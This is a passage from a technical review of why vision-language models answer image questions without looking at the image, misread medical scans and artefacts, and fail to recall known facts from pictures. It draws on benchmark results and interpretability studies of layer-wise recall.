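The models averaged 70% to 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top. The researchers suggest that good medical questions are hard to write and that knowing which diseases are common helps a model guess.

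The mirage score is not corrected for lucky guesses, which matters because the radiology benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The paper's detailed counts for three of the models also show almost no difference between fields, with implied average scores of 63% on microscopy, 63% on a medical exam benchmark and 64% on MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 college subjects.

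A clearer difference appeared when Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of these three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. The table gives accuracy with images before and after the removal.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
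| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

On the remaining microscopy questions, the models scored about as well as random guessing among five options. The method itself lowers scores because it removes easy questions and lucky guesses. But it removed a similar share of each of the three benchmarks, and the models still scored well only on the general one.

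*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE and two other general benchmarks, which, unlike MMMU-Pro, test everyday photographs. Without an image, every model fell to nearly chance level, so the models could infer little from the wording of the questions. This is partly by design, since POPE balances its "yes" and "no" answers.

However, the models often needed only a rough impression of an everyday scene. Two of them lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE when the researchers deleted three quarters of the image tokens. When the researchers blacked out the object in the question, the models still said it was there 67% to 94% of the time, presumably because the surroundings suggested it. The models therefore relied on the general scene in everyday photographs, while models tested on medical benchmarks could often rely on the text. The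 two studies used different models, and the contrast may be due as much to how people write the questions as to the pictures.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, ReXVQA, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not practised on thousands of similar questions, so the result is mostly evidence of how well the benchmark's questions can be answered without images. The model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations, even though it could not process images.

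### Unprompted answers and declared guesses

A model that answers without an image might be guessing well. To test this, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions but told it that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and the same in two.

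The researchers conclude that the model works in two different ways, using hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if an image were present but not when it is openly guessing. They describe this explanation as an inference, and they tested only one model. The added instruction also asked the model to explain its answer, which could have changed the results.

The comparison still matters for benchmark design because developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model to guess, and this method will miss some of them. The declared guess is less accurate but more helpful to a user, because it shows that the upload failed.

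### Diagnoses from unreadable scans

More often, the model receives an image that is too poor for anyone to interpret. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 brain MRI images, 200 retinal scans and 200 chest X-rays, half of them healthy. The researchers added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Weak distortions left the images readable, but strong ones were meant to make diagnosis impossible, so the models should have flagged the poor quality. They did so for 19.4% of the MRI images, 12.8% of the retinal scans and 11.5% of the X-rays.

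The models did not necessarily diagnose every image they didn't flag, because Cheng and colleagues counted refusals on ethical grounds separately, and GPT-4o often refused to interpret X-rays. Rotation also makes the averages look worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of the MRI images with strong noise but none of the strongly rotated ones, which a radiologist could rotate back.

A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of one set of distorted MRI images when the prompt let it answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to answer "diseased" or "normal". An application that accepts only those two words would therefore hide most of the warnings the model could have given.

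These models are old; most date from 2024. Even on clean images, their average accuracy was only 60% to 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Newer studies have mixed results. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a "none of the above" option and either removed the mammogram or replaced it with a blank image or an unrelated photograph. When asked to rate how suspicious the breast image looked, the general-purpose models InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Two medical models did worse. Lingshu abstained only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma hardly ever did. Yet MedGemma had the best result in Cheng and colleagues' test, where it flagged 78% of the unreadable eye photographs from real hospital data. Training can make models decline more often, but *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports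 that they then also refuse some valid images.

A more current test, RadLE 2.0, gives full points for a confident correct answer, deducts as many for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes its results for 16 models on 200 radiology cases. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so for the strongest models much of the gap comes from confident mistakes. The open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

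Comparing several models' answers may not expose such mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) collected 32 difficult patient cases, and every system got the same third of them wrong while sounding confident. The systems also followed a wrong patient history when the scan contradicted it, so the text overrode an image that was present and readable. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so these are not everyday error rates.

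### When seeing takes training

The attribution tree treats detecting something and knowing what it is as separate steps. These steps are hard to separate in a scan because what viewers know affects what they notice. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, weak distortions made the Claude models classify more X-rays as diseased, probably because the models mistook the distortions for lesions. This is a perception error, but avoiding it requires knowing what motion and noise look like on an X-ray.

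Datta and colleagues found that board-certified radiologists scored 83% on 50 difficult scans, while trainees scored 45% and GPT-5 scored 30%. The trainees can presumably see as well as the radiologists, so the gap between them reflects expertise. According to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Gemini 3.0 Pro overtook the trainees a few months later but remained well below the radiologists.

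Radiologists and psychologists also examined the models' reasoning and separated perceptual errors, such as missing or inventing a finding, from interpretive ones. GPT-5 made a clear interpretive error on an X-ray of a dislocation between the collarbone and the shoulder blade. It identified the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint.

Another case is harder to classify. The scan showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed the swelling, reported many cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. Datta and colleagues call both the missed swelling and the invented cysts perceptual errors. But a lay viewer would probably have missed the swelling too, and the cysts fit the wrong diagnosis. The model may have misread the kidneys and inferred the disease, or reached the diagnosis first and reported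 cysts to match, and its written reasoning doesn't show which.

Researchers can separate the steps by supplying the findings, much as they supply a name in a two-hop question. *ABRA* (2026) does this for AI agents that work with radiology software. Given the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both got a perfect outcome score of 1.00 for assessing breast images. When they had to get the findings from the scans themselves, they scored 0.64 and 0.32 respectively. This suggests that extracting the findings is the main difficulty. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of medical knowledge, because in parts of the benchmark a model only had to pass on the supplied annotations unchanged.

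*RadSight* (2026) likewise traces unreliable diagnoses to weak low-level perception, whereas few errors on memes came from failing to use what was visible. The developers trained a model on fine visual detail before teaching it diagnosis, and it outperformed existing medical models at both. But training a model to find abnormalities on scans also teaches it what counts as abnormal, so it improves perception and knowledge together.

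The right answer can also be less certain. Anyone can look up a film's title, but people trained to read X-rays may disagree about what an X-ray shows. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3% on 80 cases. Some answers that look like confabulations may therefore be defensible readings.

### Museum objects and the wrong century

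Anyone can see that a pot is made of red clay, but dating it may depend on tool marks or a detail of the decoration. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where models get the period wrong. It defines cultural anachronism as interpreting an object through materials, techniques or ideas from another time, such as describing a sculpture from the third century BCE in the language of nineteenth-century European art.

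The TAB-VLM benchmark has 600 multiple-choice questions, 100 for each of six tasks. The questions are based on a collection of 1,600 Indian artefacts, from prehistoric to modern. Of the ten models tested, GPT-5.2 did best.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the materials that did not yet exist | 6.25% | 85.3% | 92.1% |
| Pick the object's period | 25.0% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
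| Pick the object from a different period | 25.0% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
| Pick the techniques that existed | 6.25% | 49.8% | 56.0% |
| Pick three objects from the same period | 10.0% | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Put four objects in order of age | 4.2% | 30.7% | 37.2% |
| Overall | 12.8% | 50.4% | 58.7% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so the table doesn't cover the strongest current models. The high scores for materials are also less impressive than they look, because the wrong-period options included plastic and acrylic for ancient objects, and a model could reject those just by recognising that the object is old.

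Ranjan and colleagues sorted 96 of GPT-4o's errors by hand. They attributed 63% to faulty comparison between objects, 29% to missing knowledge and 8% to misreading the image. These shares don't show how common each cause is overall, because the team took 16 errors from every task and half of the tasks involve comparing objects. They attributed all 16 ordering errors to comparison rather than missing knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 60.3% on dating single objects, since a model that misdates one of four objects by several centuries will often put them in the wrong order.

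Perception and expertise also overlap in individual mistakes. GPT-5.2 placed a weathered sculpture earlier than a well-preserved Bronze Age seal, although the seal was older. The sculpture really was more worn, but a specialist would know that wear is a poor guide to age. Models also grouped terracotta objects together regardless of period. In both cases they relied on something anyone can see, where an expert would have looked at style or technique.

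TAB-VLM is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't show what a model would write in its own words. GPT-4.1-mini's attribution of an American celery vase to a Delftware workshop is closer to what a museum visitor might be told. It is also uncertain whether Indian objects are especially difficult. GPT-4o scored 60.3% on periods and 85.3% on materials for the Indian objects, compared with 67.9% and 97.6% in a pilot with 84 Western objects. Western objects may be more common in training data, but the pilot also used different periods, such as Greek and Roman, medieval and Renaissance, which may be easier to tell apart.

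## Why can a model know a fact and still miss it when shown a picture?

In the errors that Vo and colleagues labelled unrecallable facts, the model could confirm what the picture showed and had learned the fact, but failed to recall the fact from the picture. In the film still example, such a model could name the comedy correctly and retell its plot when given the title, but would make up a different plot when asked what is happening in the picture.

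The leading explanation is that a language model retrieves facts about a name early in its processing, when it may not yet have identified what a picture shows. The evidence for this is fairly strong for one family of older open models and more mixed for others.

### How a name leads to a fact

A language model is a stack of layers, 28 of them in the open model GPT-J. Every token has a state, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer adds two updates to it:

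new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that processes each token separately, and researchers think MLPs store many of the facts a model has learned. Each token passes through the layers once, from first to last, so layer 5 can't use anything the model computes in layer 20.

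*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) traces how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early layers, the MLPs add associated facts to the last token of the name. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then moves to the last token of the sentence. In the upper layers, attention copies the fact that fits the relation from the name to that last token, where the model produces its answer.

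The model collects facts about a name before it processes the later words that show which fact is needed, because a token can only draw on the tokens before it. When researchers translated GPT-2's late-layer state for "Iron Man" into words, they got "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark", among others. They also blocked the last token's attention to different parts of the sentence to see what the answer depended on. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers.

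Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers from two text-only models, and observed the final extraction step in about 70% of those answers. Other models recall facts differently. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that attention in the earliest layers contributes more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models. In both cases, the early layers still play a large part in the lookup.

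### What changes with a picture

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Late to Recall* that this early lookup often doesn't happen for pictures. In their example, a model is asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. If the question names the glacier, the early MLPs can add "Argentina" to the model's representation of the name. If the question uses a picture instead, the language model receives the glacier as several hundred image tokens.

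In the LLaVA family, these image tokens have little in common with word tokens. The researchers compared the two using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average, ignoring sign, was between 0.06 and 0.08. According to Venhoff and colleagues, the model identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, after the layers that would have supplied "Argentina".

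### Fourteen models compared with their text versions

To measure how much recall suffers, Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a pool of 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They first asked each VLM to name the entity in the picture, and dropped the question if the VLM failed. They then asked the VLM the question with the picture, and asked its backbone, the text-only language model it was built from, the same question with the entity's name in place of the picture. Each pair of VLM and backbone answered 1,000 questions.

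The table covers three designs. Adapter models connect an existing language model to a vision encoder, native models are trained on images and text together from the start, and the cross-attention model processes the image through extra attention blocks. Native models have no separate backbone, so their text scores come from the same model.

| Model | Design | Name given | Picture shown | Difference in points |
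|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | −18 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | −17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | −16 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | −12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | −11 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | −5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | −5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | −4 |
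| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | −4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | −2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | +4 |

Eleven of the fourteen models did worse with the picture, although chance could account for a gap of two or three points on 1,000 questions. The large gaps are all in adapter models. Size alone doesn't prevent them, since Pixtral-Large has 124 billion parameters and still lost 12 points. The Qwen models are adapter models too, but their developers trained them on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data, and Venhoff and colleagues think this much training explains their good results.

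The scores can be compared within a row but not down a column, because each VLM was asked only about the entities it had recognised. These losses are therefore in addition to any recognition errors. Pixtral-12B failed to give an acceptable name for about 24% of the pictures. Sometimes it used a different wording or a name that was too broad, and sometimes it confused similar entities, such as two ocean liners. It identified a picture of a hotel as "European Union", apparently because of the flag on the building.

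### Finding the layers responsible

A lower score doesn't show where recall fails, so the researchers looked inside five of the models: LLaVA-MORE, the two LLaVA-1.5 models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They began with attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. They ran a question normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the name or the image tokens, which disrupted the answer. For each attention or MLP part, they multiplied the change in its output by the sensitivity of the final answer to such a change:

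attribution score = |Σ sensitivity × (normal output − noisy output)|

In the text-only backbones, scores were high in the early layers at the name and in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. This matches the route that Geva and colleagues found. When answering from pictures, Gemma and Qwen had high scores in both places, but the LLaVA models had them only in the later one.

The researchers then used activation patching on the LLaVA models, which copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. For each model, they took 100 questions that the VLM had got wrong and its backbone had got right. They copied the output of the backbone's early MLPs from when it processed the name into the VLM as it processed the picture. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average.

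A picture has no name tokens, so the researchers inserted the numbers at the position that seemed most likely to push the VLM towards the backbone's answer. Inserting them at random positions recovered 16%. This comparison favours the chosen positions, because the researchers used the backbone's answer to select them and the backbone was always right on these questions. The researchers also reported the best of several layer ranges.

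The experiment shows that output from the early MLPs can supply missing knowledge, but it provides less evidence about why the VLM lacked that knowledge. The inserted output may already contain "Argentina", so it could help regardless of what caused the failure. Back-patching tests the timing explanation more directly. Researchers copy the VLM's own image states from later layers into earlier ones, which gives an entity recognised late a second chance at the lookup. This recovered only 13%, less than random patching. The result doesn't refute the timing explanation, since the early layers may be unable to use states in the form that later layers produce, but the explanation has weaker support than the 35% suggests.

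The third method was probing, in which the researchers trained a simple classifier at every layer to predict what a picture showed, using 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet categories. Accuracy was high at every layer for Gemma and Qwen, but for the LLaVA models it was poor in the early layers and rose sharply from the middle onwards. The classifiers used the states of the question's tokens, so a low score could mean that the model had not yet recognised the object, or that it had but the information had not reached those tokens. ImageNet categories are also much broader than particular people, films or buildings.

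### Writing the name down first

If recognition comes too late for the lookup, having the model write down what it recognises before answering should help. The name then passes through the early layers like any other text. Venhoff and colleagues tested this with a prompt that told the VLM to describe the image, identify the entity, summarise facts about it and then answer. They gave the backbones a similar prompt without the image steps.

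With step-by-step prompting, Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, almost level with its backbone's 72%. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash closed their small gaps, and LLaVA-1.5-13B halved its gap from 16 points to 8. But LLaVA-MORE gained no more than its backbone, so its 18-point gap remained, and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18% while its backbone improved from 30% to 35%. Venhoff and colleagues note that this prompting often made answers less structured.

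Late recognition can't explain all of these gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 15 points, as much as Pixtral-Large, although its original gap was only two points and the probes suggested it recognised objects early. Its backbone improved by only five points. The picture prompt also asked for a longer explanation than the text prompt, and describing a picture may bring out useful details besides the name.

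### Recognised early, used late

Cohen and colleagues had already suspected that late recognition caused the gap they measured on PopVQA. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a similar share of its text accuracy in their study and in that of Venhoff and colleagues, 39% in one and 37% in the other, even though the questions differed. The accuracy of a larger model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, still fell from 65.6% with the name to 53.4% with the picture.

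When Cohen and colleagues asked for the spouse, parent, sibling or child of a person in a picture, a common mistake was to name the person pictured. These answers also suggest that the model recognised the person but did not go on to recall the relative.

To find out when the identity leaves the image tokens, the researchers replaced the states of one picture's image tokens with those of another partway through the model's processing. In one case, they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a picture of LeBron James and swapped in the states for the Spotify logo. The model always named the new entity when the swap came at any layer up to 14, and mostly named the original when it came at about layer 20 or later. In two LLaVA-MORE models with different vision encoders, the change also came after the middle layer.

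Another experiment shows that the model often doesn't need many layers to recognise the entity, although the earlier finding could mean that it does. Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens as they entered the language model, so that the layers up to 20 could read them but not update them. One LLaVA-MORE model still identified almost half of its entities, and the other more than 30%. For these pictures, the vision encoder had already supplied enough information.

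Showing a picture reduced accuracy at least as much for entities the models recognised early as for those they recognised late, which is evidence against late recognition as the cause of the loss. In the model with the CLIP encoder, accuracy dropped by 18.2 points for entities recognised early and 15.4 for those recognised late. With the SigLIP encoder, the drops were 18.3 and 17.0 points. The drops were larger for entities recognised early even though the models knew more facts about them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an entity's identity is present in the image tokens but doesn't reach the question early enough for the model to use it.

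The same distinction is central to *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), which studied three smaller adapter models and focused on PaliGemma-3B. It found that image tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model. For instance, the nearest neighbours of a patch showing a blueberry were patches with related content. Word tokens started out grouped mainly with spelling variants and acquired more meaning as they passed through the layers.

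The image tokens also changed little from layer to layer. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied early image states into the last layers of PaliGemma-3B, the output diverged from normal by only 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same with the text. Attention to the image peaked near the last layers. The researchers conclude that the model first processes the text and only then retrieves information from the image.

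*LatentLens* (2026) supports the idea that meaning is present early. Older methods for translating internal states into words often produced nonsense for image tokens, especially in early layers. *LatentLens* instead compares image tokens with words in context, and finds that the tokens are interpretable at every layer. Meaning may therefore have seemed to appear late in earlier work partly because of the methods used. But an early token that means "eye" or "blueberry" doesn't prove that the model recognises a particular person, such as Robin Williams, that early.

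These findings support Venhoff and colleagues' claim that the model uses visual information too late, but revise their explanation for the delay. The picture may already contain what the model needs, but in a form that the early lookup can't use. This would fit the low similarity between LLaVA's image tokens and words. *Through the LENS* (2026) also finds that images and text come together late in LLaVA. It sorts internal states into groups and calls a group mixed if neither images nor text makes up 80% of it. Layer 8 had no mixed groups, layer 16 had 55, and layer 29 had 472, which was still only 5.7% of the total.

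Shanbhag and colleagues provide limited evidence on this question because their main prompt was to count the objects in an image, which didn't require factual recall. They used 100 to 200 samples and did not retrain a model to test their explanation. They also got mixed results when they tried to show that attention to the image affects the answer. Suppressing the 20 attention heads that focused most on the image lowered caption accuracy from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%.

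### When a picture has no name

Late use would matter less if a VLM could reason directly with what it sees. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that VLMs often turn visual problems into verbal ones, and do badly when they have no word for what they see.

In one test, models saw a shape in one image and had to find the same shape among four in another. When reasoning step by step, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 97.3% on familiar shapes such as stars but only 27.3% on random squiggles, where guessing would score 25%. Comparing its internal states for the squiggles picked the right match 74.2% of the time, so the model had much of the visual information but failed to use it. Reasoning in words lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. The models described features such as a "roof-like structure" and then used the description to pick the wrong squiggle.

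The researchers then taught Qwen3-VL-2B a name for each squiggle. Without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with human names and 62.8% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2". Once the model had learned to call a squiggle a "brick", it could look for the other squiggle with that name. Names weren't essential, though, because the model scored 98.7% on new squiggles when Shahgir and colleagues trained it on matching itself. It also did well on mazes, which it had never seen in training.

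A similar pattern appeared with art. The models were asked which of four paintings matched a reference painting in style, and the correct answer was the one by the same artist. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0% when it could recognise the artists and 37.2% when it couldn't. The unfamiliar paintings may also have been harder to compare, since internal comparisons did worse on them too. Still, the result suggests that a VLM that can't name a regional painter may lack biographical facts and also have difficulty seeing which other paintings resemble the one it is shown.

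Shahgir and colleagues also tracked how names emerge inside Gemma-3-12B by translating the state of an image token into its most likely word at each layer. For a picture of the singer Jungkook, the words were unrelated until around layer 34, when his name appeared, followed by the name of his band, BTS. This looks like recognition followed by recall, but it seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues, whose probes (trained classifiers) found object information in Gemma from the earliest layers. The methods may explain the difference, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't yet represent as a word, and the translation method is known to work poorly in early layers.

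### A delay without a loss of recall

Another test suggests that models can take longer to process pictures even when they recall facts from them well. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement about an entity, followed by a question that either named the entity or showed a picture of it. The statement might place a landmark in the wrong country. The researchers used only entities the models recognised and facts they could recall without the false statement.

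The models usually followed the text when the question named the entity, but they gave the memorised fact more often when the question showed a picture instead. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country for 2% of buildings when it had the name and 83% when it had the picture. When asked who made an artwork, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memorised artist 4% of the time with the artwork's name and 52% with its picture.

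The timing explanation is consistent with the picture leading to more recall from memory. Paraselli and colleagues found that, with a named entity, early attention to the false statement suppresses the MLPs that would supply the remembered fact. With a picture, the model identifies the entity too late for this suppression to work, so it still recalls the fact. Blocking attention from the entity to the statement shifted answers strongly towards memory for names but only slightly for pictures.

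Some models in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark recalled facts from pictures about as well as from names. These models may recognise a picture early enough to look up a fact, but too late to check it against the text. Gemma-3-27B did about as well with pictures as with names, while the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still showed a gap for some questions, so size doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Failures that show up inside the model

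In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used a stricter filter than the earlier comparisons. They kept a question only if the model could identify the object in the picture and answer correctly when it had both the picture and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer from an uninformative image. Across seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families, accuracy averaged 84.7% when the question named the object and 42.05% when only the picture identified it.

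The text score is high partly because the filter removed facts the models didn't know. The halving therefore measures lost access better than a raw score would, but it doesn't mean that half of all ordinary questions about pictures fail because of lost access.

The largest drop came on an arithmetic task that required no knowledge of the world. The models saw a handwritten digit and had to add it to another number or multiply the two. They got 98.66% right when the digit was written in the question, but 31.28% when the question referred to the picture, as in "the digit in the image + 17 =", even though they had identified the digit correctly when asked. They therefore seem to have trouble using almost anything they recognise in a picture as the starting point for another step, whether or not that step is looking up a fact.

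Text-only models have a related problem with two-hop questions. To name the mother of the inventor of the transistor, a model first has to work out who the inventor was. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the intermediate entity correctly but often didn't use it in their higher layers.

Ashok and colleagues also found that in LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, the eventual answer became more likely at earlier layers when recall succeeded than when it failed. They trained a probe on the model's state at layer 20 to predict failures, and it was 92.55% accurate on landmarks, 94.61% on foods, 98.07% on a general set of objects and 99.34% on digits. A standard measure based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words reached only 55% to 68%.

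Vo and colleagues' probes could hardly separate facts a model lacked from facts it couldn't recall. Ashok and colleagues' probes had an easier task because the team had already removed the facts their model lacked. On OKVQA, a set of more varied questions that require outside knowledge, their probe's accuracy dropped to 64.32%, compared with 60.16% for the standard measure.

The probe was still of some practical use on OKVQA. When the researchers trained it on the other datasets and used it to choose which OKVQA questions the model should answer, the model answered 66.6% of them, compared with 58.0% when they used the standard measure. The error rate on those answers fell from 42.1% to 39.2%, so about two in five were still wrong.

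### How large the gap is in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or no longer current, but *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. The study replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in 1,516 multiple-choice exam questions with pictures of the same things. Every model did worse with the pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, and averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others.

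The image format caused little of the loss in accuracy. Adding blank white images to the original questions changed accuracy by no more than one point, and pictures of the written words lowered accuracy much less than pictures of the objects did. But Hua and colleagues didn't check whether each model had recognised each object, so some of the loss may come from failed recognition. Two human annotators, choosing from four options, identified the intended concept in 92.0% and 89.2% of a sample of the pictures, so some pictures were unclear.

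Step-by-step prompting did not reliably reduce this gap. The gap widened by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed by a similar amount for the 8B version. Paraselli and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step reasoning had little effect in their test. Reasoning models have smaller gaps, but Hua and colleagues think this comes from the models' training, because prompting other models to reason didn't produce the same result.

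Late use of the image therefore plausibly explains much of the loss in LLaVA-style models. It is a less complete explanation for models trained on images from the start or for a very long time, which often have small recall gaps. Researchers can't run these internal experiments on closed models such as GPT-4o without access to their layers.

### The right kind of wrong answer

A model that misses "Argentina" will often name another country, and research on text-only models partly explains why. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that the model adds together several contributions to produce the answer. Some attention heads respond to the Colosseum and raise the scores of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others respond mainly to "country"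 and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whichever building the sentence mentions.

Normally "Italy" gets support from both sources, so the model chooses it. If a VLM handles the glacier question similarly, Argentina would have less support when the picture doesn't trigger recall of facts about Perito Moreno, while the word "country" would still favour countries in general. The model could then choose another country, perhaps one that it associates with mountains and ice. Nobody appears to have tested this directly with pictures. It would explain why the wrong answer is a country, but not why the model answers at all instead of saying that it doesn't know.

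## Why does a model answer when it does not know?

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decline to name what an image shows when they can't identify it. Its 3,500 questions ask only for a name, such as "What bird is in the picture?" or "Which film or TV series is this image from?" The benchmark leaves out questions that require reading text in the image, doing arithmetic or recalling a second fact, so a wrong answer usually means the model failed to recognise what the image shows. The team works at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, and tested the company's models along with others.

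### Wrong answers and declined questions

An answer counted as correct if it gave the reference name or something more specific. It counted as declined if the model wrote that it didn't know, told the user to search elsewhere, or gave neither useful nor false information. Everything else counted as wrong. A language model sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human checkers on 157 of 160 sampled answers.

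The last column of the table shows how often a model answered anyway when it didn't have the right name:

share answered anyway = (100 − correct − declined) / (100 − correct)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 52.0 / 52.6, or 99%.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Share answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | 95% |
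| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 9.1% | 68.7% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 declined far more often than any other model in the study, but it still answered almost four out of five of the questions it couldn't get right. Models that knew less did not decline more often. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 17.7% of the questions correctly and declined none.

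These figures leave out the 500 questions about notable people. Zhou and colleagues did not report the closed commercial models' scores on those questions because the models refused so many of them, which they attribute to privacy and safety rules. Developers can evidently get a model to refuse many questions, but these refusals depend on the subject of the picture rather than on whether the model knows the answer.

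### How many of the wrong answers are confabulations?

The shares in the last column overstate confabulation because some answers marked wrong were true. Zhou and colleagues required a name as specific as the question called for, so "dog" was marked wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. They report that models often answered with general terms such as "flower" in the nature and culture categories. Such answers, like "Bonfire festival" for Huobajie, are neither confabulations nor abstentions.

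Hedged answers count as wrong too. In an example from the grading instructions, a model writes that it isn't sure but the answer may be B, when the answer is A. This counts as an error even though the model did not state B as fact. The published results don't separate vague and hedged answers from confident false names, so nobody can calculate the rate of confabulation from them.

The prompt also encouraged answering by asking for "as much detail as possible". Models might decline more often if a user writes only "What is this?" The wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 received the same prompt and still declined one question in six.

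Accuracy would also be higher on ordinary pictures, because the researchers filtered out easy questions. They ran the questions through five leading models, dropped those that all five answered correctly, and removed some of the other easy ones. All five models failed on 28% of the remaining questions. The harder questions tended to be about things whose names are rarer in a large vocabulary drawn from web data, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from entities that appear rarely in training data.

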